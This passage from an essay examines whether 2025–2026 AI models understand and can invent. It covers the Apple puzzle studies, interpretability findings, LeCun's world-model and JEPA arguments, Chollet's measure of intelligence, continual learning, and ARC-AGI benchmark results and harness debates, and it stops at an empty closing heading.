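On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds solved almost none. As the reasoning models neared that size, they began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help on either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

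Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. In that puzzle, three actors and their three agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer River Crossing puzzles of this size because they are rarer on the web. The comparison fits the imitation view particularly well because how often a puzzle appears online shouldn't affect a solver that works purely from the rules.

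Critics soon found faults in the design. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves, and the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens for each. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several leading models did very well at 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. This preliminary test suggests that the models had the general method but failed when writing out all the moves.

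The Apple researchers replied in a revised version of their paper, which dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The collapse remained, beginning at 7 or 8 disks, well within the output limit. With 10 disks, the first mistake typically came within about 100 moves. The researchers also defended the ban on programs, comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must work out integrals by hand so the teacher can see whether they understand.

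The output limit therefore can't explain the early mistakes. But those mistakes don't prove that the models had no grasp of the puzzle, since many programmers who could write the Tower of Hanoi program in a few minutes would slip somewhere in 1,023 moves by hand. Writing the program doesn't prove understanding either, because it is a textbook exercise that the models have probably seen many times. The experiment does show that these models, all from early 2025, couldn't carry out a long procedure reliably. Fable 5.2's eight-day operating system project doesn't settle whether that weakness remains, because its agents had tools and tests to catch their mistakes.

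### What researchers find inside the models

Good imitation and understanding can produce the same words, so some researchers look at the network's internal activity instead. The model trained only on Othello moves is still the clearest case. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position.

A similar, later experiment trained a model on programs in Karel, a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. The model came to represent what the programs do as well as how they are written. It also wrote correct programs that were shorter on average than the ones in its training data, which is hard to explain as copying.

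These were small models in simple, closed worlds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described something more general in a full-sized language model. It drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, most of what the brain does is automatic, but a small part becomes available to the whole system, so that a person can report it and reason with it.

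To look for a counterpart, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the tool measures how each piece of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. It reveals concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not the model goes on to mention them. The researchers found a set of such concepts in the network's middle layers and argue that this set works like a workspace, holding material that the model can report and use flexibly.

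Anthropic was studying its own model, but it invited outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Their questions influenced the report while Anthropic was still writing it. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

Findings like these count against taking the parrot comparison literally. A system that only strings words together by how they combine would not need to represent a board it was never shown, or to have a common store of concepts. But the findings don't show that a model is conscious, and *J-Space* adds that they don't show the opposite either. Bender and Koller could also still ask what connects the model's language to actual bears, because the Jacobian lens identifies a concept by the words it tends to lead to,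 so finding "bear" active in a network shows a connection to other language. A representation can also be inaccurate, as the impossible New York street maps showed.

### Understanding and inventing

People conclude from the imitation argument that chatbots don't understand and therefore can't invent. Chatbots might lack understanding, depending on what one means by it, but it doesn't follow that they can't invent.

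Evolution shows that invention doesn't require understanding. It produced wings and eyes by varying what already existed and keeping what worked, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "competence without comprehension". Engineers have copied the method. In 2006 NASA launched an oddly bent wire antenna designed by a program that repeatedly varied designs and kept the ones that performed best. Whether something counts as an invention doesn't depend on what went on inside the inventor. Similarly, the November 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed a proof checker, which doesn't test whether Claude understood the proof.

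Scientists can also use a system's contributions without first determining what it understands. Jedlička's survey of AI in science, *Quo Vadis?* (2026), argues that AI is already a significant participant in discovery, but lists hallucinations and the need for human oversight among its shortcomings.

Lack of understanding could still limit what a system invents. Evolution works without foresight because it can fail an enormous number of times. A system with a fast and reliable checker can also fail many times. But if each test is a five-year clinical trial, someone has to rule out most of the bad ideas beforehand, which requires a good sense of what would happen if they were tried. Choosing a problem requires similar judgment, because no checker can score the choice. The imitation argument is therefore a much stronger objection to autonomous invention than to invention with a person in charge.

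## The case that general intelligence needs models of the physical world

Yann LeCun accepts that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where people already reason in words and symbols. In Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), he explains their success by saying that "language is easy". But he denies that a system trained on language can learn how the physical world behaves, which he thinks human-level intelligence requires. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs).

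Yann LeCun wants to build world models instead of language models. A system could use a world model for planning, as he explains in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) traces many of today's efforts to build world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. LeCun argues that text contains too little information to teach a system such a model, that the way language models predict text doesn't work for sights and sounds, and that planning requires predicting the effects of one's actions.

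### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun gave his fullest recent version of the data argument in September 2026 at ECCV, a computer vision conference. His figures are in an edited Chinese transcript, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. The public text on the internet is about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take one person about 400,000 years to read.

A child's two eyes send signals to the brain along about 2 million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each carries about 1 byte a second. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. (The transcript has 60,000 hours, but four years contain only about 35,000.) At 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as all that text contains. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*,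 LeCun compares the same quantity to about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate per fibre, which LeCun has changed. His current figures give the child and the largest language models the same amount of data. In an earlier version, recorded in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), he assumed 10 bytes a second per fibre and a lower estimate for text, so the child had seen 50 times more data than the models.

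Bytes are also a poor measure of what someone can learn. A baby may look at the same ceiling for an hour. The sentence "Unsupported objects fall" is only 24 bytes, but LeCun says infants need about nine months to grasp the idea by watching. He answers this objection by saying that repetition helps, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find. This is reasonable, but it makes the byte count less important. People who are born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still develop ordinary human intelligence. They touch, hear and move through the world, so their case counts against the need for huge amounts of visual data but not against the need for physical experience.

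### Why predicting every detail might fail

LeCun also objects to the method itself, regardless of the amount of data. A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, so it can express uncertainty by giving "rain" a probability of 0.6 and "snow" 0.3. It can't do the same with whole video frames, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, and no network can list a probability for each.

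Suppose a model instead has to predict a single frame, and training penalises the squared error of each pixel. The video shows a pen balanced on its tip, equally likely to fall left or right. A pixel on the left will be dark (1) if the pen falls that way and light (0) if it doesn't. Predicting 1 or 0 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Training therefore favours a frame with two faint grey pens, even though the pen never falls both ways. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's explanation of this blurry average.

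In his keynote, LeCun uses the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame may depend on whether somebody walks in, which the current frame doesn't reveal. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on details it can't predict. LeCun concludes that researchers should stop using generative methods to understand the real world. He says these methods work for language "because it's discrete" but fail on continuous, noisy data.

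Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future instead of averaging them all, but their sharp pictures can still be wrong. In an example from Quartz, someone in a generated video puts down a cup of coffee and picks it up a minute later, by which time the cup may have changed colour, moved across the table or vanished. A robot needs to predict accurately where the cup will be, while background details such as the wallpaper hardly matter.

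### Predicting a summary instead

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than the pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, tested it on a large scale at Meta.

A network called an encoder turns a video clip into long lists of numbers, which serve as its summary. During training, the researchers hide parts of a clip, and a second network, the predictor, tries to work out the summary of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Training reduces this error:

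‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖

x is the clip with parts missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Δ tells the predictor which parts are missing. E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Because the target is a summary, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and keep what follows a pattern, such as the path of a thrown ball.

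The encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every clip the same summary, but the system would then learn nothing. The slowly updated copy is meant to prevent this, because training can't directly adjust it to make the target easier to predict.

The first stage used more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. It taught the model how scenes change but not how a robot's movements change them. To teach that, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, along with data on how the arms moved. This predictor takes a summary of the present scene and a proposed movement, and produces a summary of the next scene.

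To use the model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the goal. The planner tries many sequences of movements inside the model and chooses the one whose final predicted summary is closest to the photograph's summary. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, each action takes about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates pixels.

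LeCun says language models lack this kind of planning. He said in Davos that he can't imagine building agents unable to predict the consequences of their actions. A chatbot agent sometimes writes out what it expects a command to do, but nothing in its design requires it to compare the predicted results of several commands before choosing one.

### What the robots managed

Assran and colleagues ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories. It had no training data from either place and no training for the particular tasks. The arm reached a target position every time. Handling a cup or a box was harder:

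| Task | Success with cup | Success with box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% |
| Pick up the object and place it | 80% | 65% |

The scores for picking up and placing an object, in the last row, are higher than those for grasping, even though the task includes grasping. For that task, people also gave the system photographs of intermediate steps, which may have helped.

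Doing this in an unfamiliar laboratory after so little robot data is impressive, but the result also raises a problem for LeCun's data argument. The system trained on a million hours of video, more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and still failed to grasp a box three times out of four. The video had a much lower resolution than a child's eyes, and the model had no control over where the camera pointed. Even so, if visual data were what AI mainly lacked, one would expect that much of it to produce better results.

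A later paper, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), improves the method and reports better average performance across its tasks. It lists real-world data as a next step and notes that planning is slow and still requires a goal. That requirement matters for invention because a planner can look for ways to reach a result somebody has specified, but it can't decide which result is worth having.

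In a November 2026 preprint, LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku study how a system could learn from something that has already happened. In their example, reported in Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), an unknown current pushes a boat off course, and the question is where the boat would have ended up if it had steered differently in the same current. They prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't answer this by itself, however much data it has. Their method uses the observed result to infer what it can about the current, then applies that to the other steering choices.

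In four physics simulators, this raised R², the share of variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, from 38–46% to 86–96%. The ability would help an inventor tell whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea or bad conditions. But simulators are much simpler than workshops, and other researchers have not yet reviewed the paper.

### What AMI Labs has to show

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, and Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) reports that the company is building world models for industry. AMI Labs has said little about how well these models work. A TechCrunch report, summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), names the company as a leading example of the field's secrecy.

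Outsiders must therefore judge the approach mostly from preprints by LeCun and his collaborators. Tech Times found that the late-May preprints supported JEPA's aims but also showed that current models were still brittle. In a study posted on 29 October, LeCun and Balestriero claim that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). If that holds up, it is evidence that size alone doesn't produce a good world model, though a system with a good world model may still be unable to do a job.

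LeCun told an audience at Brown in April that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence. It would therefore be unfair to hold the lack of a finished system in 2026 against him, but it does mean that he is comparing an approach with little to show so far to systems that already do a lot of useful work.

### Language models as one part

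Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agrees with LeCun that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, but he doesn't think the field has to start again. In January 2026 he said perhaps "one or two more breakthroughs" were needed and put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. According to Kahn, the gaps Hassabis named were learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

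His definition of AGI is more demanding than most because it includes the highest levels of human creativity. He therefore expects such a system to come up with important conjectures as well as prove other people's. DeepMind is also developing world models, such as Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds where agents can learn by trial and error.

Eric Xing, the president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, takes a similar position. He says text provides valuable knowledge but not practical skill, just as nobody learns to swim from theory alone. His institute's PAN 2, released in November 2026, takes a starting scene and a written description of an action and produces a video of what might happen. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the model first predicts changes in an internal representation,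 as a JEPA does, and then turns the prediction into video. People can then compare the video with what really happens, which is much harder to do with the numbers in the internal representation.

LeCun's own research is some of the best evidence that the approaches can work together. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, and the combination set records among models of its size on several video question-answering tests. The encoder learned from video without any text, but the language model could still use what it had learned.

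### How far the replies go

LeCun may well be right that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone, but the leading systems now train on more than text. Google has trained its Gemini models on images, audio and video since the first version. GPT-6 Astra takes images as input and operates ordinary software by looking at the screen. It scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*. However, software screens are much more orderly than physical settings such as a kitchen.

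Text also contains the results of other people's experience. An engineer can look up the strength of steel in a table without breaking any beams, and a language model was trained on the same tables. This weakens the comparison with a child, who has to work out most of basic physics alone. Text is a worse source for things people rarely write down because everybody knows them, such as how hard to grip a paper cup.

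The robot results are the most direct challenge to LeCun. Claude Fable 5.2, a model built mainly for language and code, did very well with RoboDojo's simulated robot. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. These results can't be fairly ranked against V-JEPA 2's, because the tasks, robots and training all differ. But they make it hard to defend LeCun's claim at Brown that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

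His partial answer is that companies can collect a lot of data for one task and train a system to imitate it, but the system may fail as soon as the task changes. That could explain success on a production line. The RoboDojo score is harder to explain this way if Anthropic is right that it never explicitly trained Fable 5.2 for such tasks.

Even if LeCun is entirely right about the physical world, a lot of invention happens on paper or in code. A mathematician can prove a theorem about prime numbers without knowing how a cup falls. By LeCun's own account, language models are strong in these fields, so his argument gives little reason to doubt that they can invent there. The argument matters much more for a new engine or battery, whose inventors have to predict how materials will behave before paying to build a prototype.

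### Are these still language models?

Critics and optimists could both be right if they mean different things by "language model". Systems in 2026 still produce answers token by token, but they also take in images, are trained on scored problems and use tools. Raschka (2026) still calls them "text models" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, while describing how Astra used the mouse to redraw his photograph in a paint program.

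TechRadar also states as fact that Astra has a new architecture called recurrent depth, which would be a bigger change. In this design, the network passes its internal representation through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sify explains that this adds computation without adding parameters. If Astra did this on a large scale, it would partly answer another of LeCun's complaints, that a language model does no reasoning while producing a single token.

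However, OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and a long internal chain of thought, but doesn't mention recurrence. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, on the Chinese site 华尔街见闻, the claim comes from a report in The Information two days before the launch. The site also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computation in current leading models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. So even if Astra loops, it seems to do only modestly more sequential computation per token than GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

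A change of architecture is therefore a weak reason to say that Astra isn't a language model, and its wider training is a better one. Astra also learns from images and from the results of its own attempts, so LeCun's objection to learning from text alone doesn't apply to it, though his objection to generating tokens still does.

LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions looks wrong in digital settings. To do well in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out what its moves do, and Astra usually needed fewer moves than people. Researchers also test how well models predict a computer terminal's response to commands. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* describes one such test, on which the start-up Induction Labs says its specially trained model beat GPT-5.6 Sol. But game grids and terminals consist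 of discrete symbols, for which LeCun expects token prediction to work.

The remaining disagreement is about continuous, messy surroundings, and LeCun has suggested a good test. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time they are asked, with almost no instruction. If a system that generates tokens could do the same in a house it had never seen, his case against language models would be seriously weakened, whatever people called the system.

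## The case that today's systems do not learn as people do

The ten-year-old in LeCun's test loads the dishwasher the first time anyone asks. A robot that needed a million practice runs in simulated kitchens might pass the same test, but it would not impress some researchers, who think intelligence is the ability to learn new things from little experience. In their view, language models have so little of this ability that developers have to make up for it with vast amounts of text and training.

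Chatbots learn from far more text than people do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. Evolution is more likely to have given people a good way of learning than a large store of knowledge, because the human genome contains only about 800 megabytes of information, while Llama 3's training text would fill tens of terabytes. This weakens the reply, sometimes made by optimists, that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for the child.

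### Skill compared with preparation

François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills gives this view a formula. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), it has three main parts: priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. Without the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks, the formula is roughly:

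intelligence = the average over many tasks of G / (P + E)

G is the generalisation difficulty the system overcomes to reach a given level of skill, P is the system's priors and E is its experience. Chollet measures all three with algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something as the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can find this length, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't produce an exact score.

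Suppose three players reach the same standard at a new card game, and G is 100 for each, in made-up units. Anna starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge and gains 10 more by playing, so her result is 100/20, or 5. A computer program also starts with 10 units but needs 990 units of play, so its result is 100/1,000, or 0.1. A second program needs only 10 units of play, but its developers have already trained it on hundreds of similar card games, worth 990 units, so its result is also 0.1.

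Anyone watching would see that the program that needed 990 units of play learns slowly. The program with all the earlier training would look as quick as Anna, and an observer could tell the two apart only by checking the program's training records. Developers of the leading models don't publish such records in full, which makes it very hard to test a chatbot for intelligence in Chollet's sense.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) adds that generality becomes a matter of degree if intelligence is defined as efficient learning. If so, AGI may not arrive on any particular day.

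### Goals, generalisation and memory

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas animals learn what happens when they act. A squirrel that misjudges a jump finds out at once. In pretraining, a model gets full credit for correctly predicting bad advice, because it is scored on whether its prediction matches the text, not on whether the advice works. Sutton argues that a system without a goal can't learn from the results of its actions, because it has no standard for judging one action better than another.

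Reinforcement learning with a checker partly answers his objection, since passing the checker is a goal and the score is feedback. But this feedback normally stops when training ends. An agent whose program crashes can read the error message and try something else, but doing so doesn't change its parameters, so it may make the same mistake next week.

In an interview with Patel two months later, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". His comparison of two students illustrates essentially the same idea as Chollet's ratio. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

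Sutskever also considered the reply that evolution gave people a head start. He said evolution may well have prepared people to see and move, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He took this as a sign that people have a better method of learning. It's a good argument, though he supported it with examples rather than measurements.

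Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that agents weren't intelligent enough and were poor at handling images and using computers. They also lacked continual learning, he said, so a user couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it. He also criticised the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. A model may work for a long time and receive only one score at the end, and training then strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. A person would look back over the work and decide which parts had helped.

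Part of Karpathy's list soon became outdated, since GPT-6 Astra is skilled at using ordinary software. But as far as is publicly known, no leading chatbot updates its parameters as it works.

### Why a released model stops learning

A neural network stores what it has learned across shared parameters, so changing them to fit new material can damage what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add 1 to other numbers. When they trained it to add 2, it soon lost the ability to add 1. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid it in pretraining by mixing all the subjects together, which isn't possible when lessons arrive one at a time over months.

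Developers also have practical reasons not to let a model keep learning from its users. The same parameters serve millions of people, so something one company teaches the model might appear in a reply to its competitor. Giving every customer a separate model would be expensive. Developers also test a model for safety before release, and those tests are less informative if the model has changed since. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, was posting racist messages within a day of its release.

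A model with fixed parameters can still learn within a conversation, because everything in the conversation is part of its input. A user can invent a word, explain it once and have the model use it correctly. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes a much harder example. Researchers gave the model a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in this kind of test came from the translated sentences and very little from the grammar explanations, so the model may not have learned the language the way a linguist would.

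This learning disappears when the conversation ends unless the harness saves some of it as text. Saved text works well for facts, such as a customer's address or the layout of a large program, but much less well for skills. Patel compares passing on skills this way to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When one plays badly, the teacher writes instructions for the next, who has never held a saxophone. No instructions, however good, would let a student play well on the first try.

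Several groups have tried to let models learn permanently without forgetting what they learned before. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, in which a model writes study notes about a passage and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers. Without the passage in view, the model answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

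Jessy Lin and colleagues, also in 2025, reduced the forgetting by changing only the few parts of a model's memory that a new fact used most. After the model learned new facts this way, its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model as its own teacher. The model responds to a prompt that includes a worked demonstration, and training then moves its behaviour without the demonstration towards that response. The model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

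These results suggest that researchers can solve catastrophic forgetting. However, the experiments used small models and short series of lessons. An employee keeps learning for years, often from a single remark or mistake, and nobody has publicly shown a language model doing anything close to that.

### Puzzles that should resist practice

Chollet released the first ARC test with his 2019 paper to try to measure learning while keeping preparation roughly equal. The puzzles require only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, basic geometry and the idea of an object. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on the others should help only a little.

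In ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after", and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, any black area completely enclosed by green lines turns yellow. Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that people on average solved about 64% of the tasks in one public set. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the test that year. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

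ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or give symbols a meaning. One puzzle includes a key that links the number of holes in a shape to a colour, and the solver must use it to recolour other shapes. At least two people solved each task within two attempts, although the average participant solved only 60%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% that spring. Models scored high on tests of academic knowledge but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the field published in March 2026, took this gap as evidence that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. By July 2026, Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

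ARC-AGI-3 came out the same month as the survey and replaced the earlier format with turn-based games that have no instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player must explore, infer the goal and work out how the game works. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that the moving squares are patrols or what counts as winning.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the scoring was strict at launch, with each game's benchmark set by the second-best of ten first-time players. A system's score on a level is the ratio of that person's number of actions to its own, squared and capped at 100%. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

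People solved every game, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. Someone who needed 15 actions on a level where the second-best player needed 10 would score only 44% for that level. Even so, the early AI scores were very low.

| Model | Tested by | Standard harness | Developer's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
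| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | no figure |

When GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score scandalously bad compared with people but scandalously good compared with other models. He noted that if the trend continued, the best models would be near the maximum by the end of the year, which is roughly what happened. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%. That score can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 79% without knowing which harness produced it.

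### Remembering the last move

A model's parameters stay fixed while it plays one of these games, so everything it learns from its earlier moves has to stay in its input. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's context management, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

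OpenAI raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credited with solving longstanding problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. With the two settings on, the model scored 38.3%. (This is nearly five times 7.8%, though OpenAI speaks of a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.)

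Astra's results show how much this kind of memory matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with OpenAI's settings, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points above its best result with the standard harness, which used maximum effort. ARC Prize also found that, on the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's settings.

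It seems unfair to call the 99.9% a trick, as some critics did. People playing the games remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a model that keeps its reasoning is closer to a human player's position than one that must start each turn from its notes. Chollet has accepted settings of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

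He has good reason to rule those out. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built by hand. It scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the people who built the harness had done the learning.

The 62.7% figure is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. It also suggests that Astra wasn't very good at deciding what to write down, which would matter in a project whose whole record is too long to fit in the model's input.

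### Quick learning or a lot of practice

The high scores may mean that models have become good at learning new things, like Anna with her card game. Or they may mean that developers trained the models on so many similar puzzles that little was left to learn, as with the program that had already practised on hundreds of card games.

ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden so that models can't memorise them. The way Astra played these hidden games supports the first interpretation. It invented a compact notation to record where objects were, how they behaved and its plans. With OpenAI's settings, it needed on average about half as many actions per level as the median player who finished the level, which is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Before launch, the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded, but models that figured out how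 a game worked generally played it efficiently.

Hidden games rule out memorised answers, but developers can still train models on the format. They appear to have done so with the older tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solving grids given to it as plain digits. The prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning used the test's colour code, in which 3 means green. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

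The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores raises the same suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Nobody has shown that it did, and ARC Prize credits better reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

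Witness is one person's benchmark, and a single game is too little evidence for a verdict. The result still matters to the question of invention, because many inventions are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. It would help to know how Astra and Fable 5.2 perform on Witness.

Sceptics can also point to the cost of high scores. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and its 99.9% run about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. But large budgets are becoming a weaker explanation for high scores. In ARC Prize's yearly contest, entrants must work offline with limited computing. The best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project, won with 91.25%, using open-source AI. OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen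 KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winners' own press release, says that four teams passed the 85% needed for the main prize, which nobody had won before.

A score like that without a huge budget is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the system practiced beforehand. The 2025 winners had trained their system on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles. During the test, it also briefly adjusted its parameters to each new puzzle, which is real learning from a few examples, though limited to one kind of puzzle.

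*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that ARC may measure aptitude for a certain class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra makes this more plausible, since it reportedly has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but often fails to work out what its users want. Still, a system that had only practised ARC-like games should do badly on games with new mechanics, and Astra hardly ever failed. The evidence suggests that models have become much better at learning within a task, but also that a large but unknown amount of preparation makes them look like faster learners than they are.

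### What ARC Prize says now

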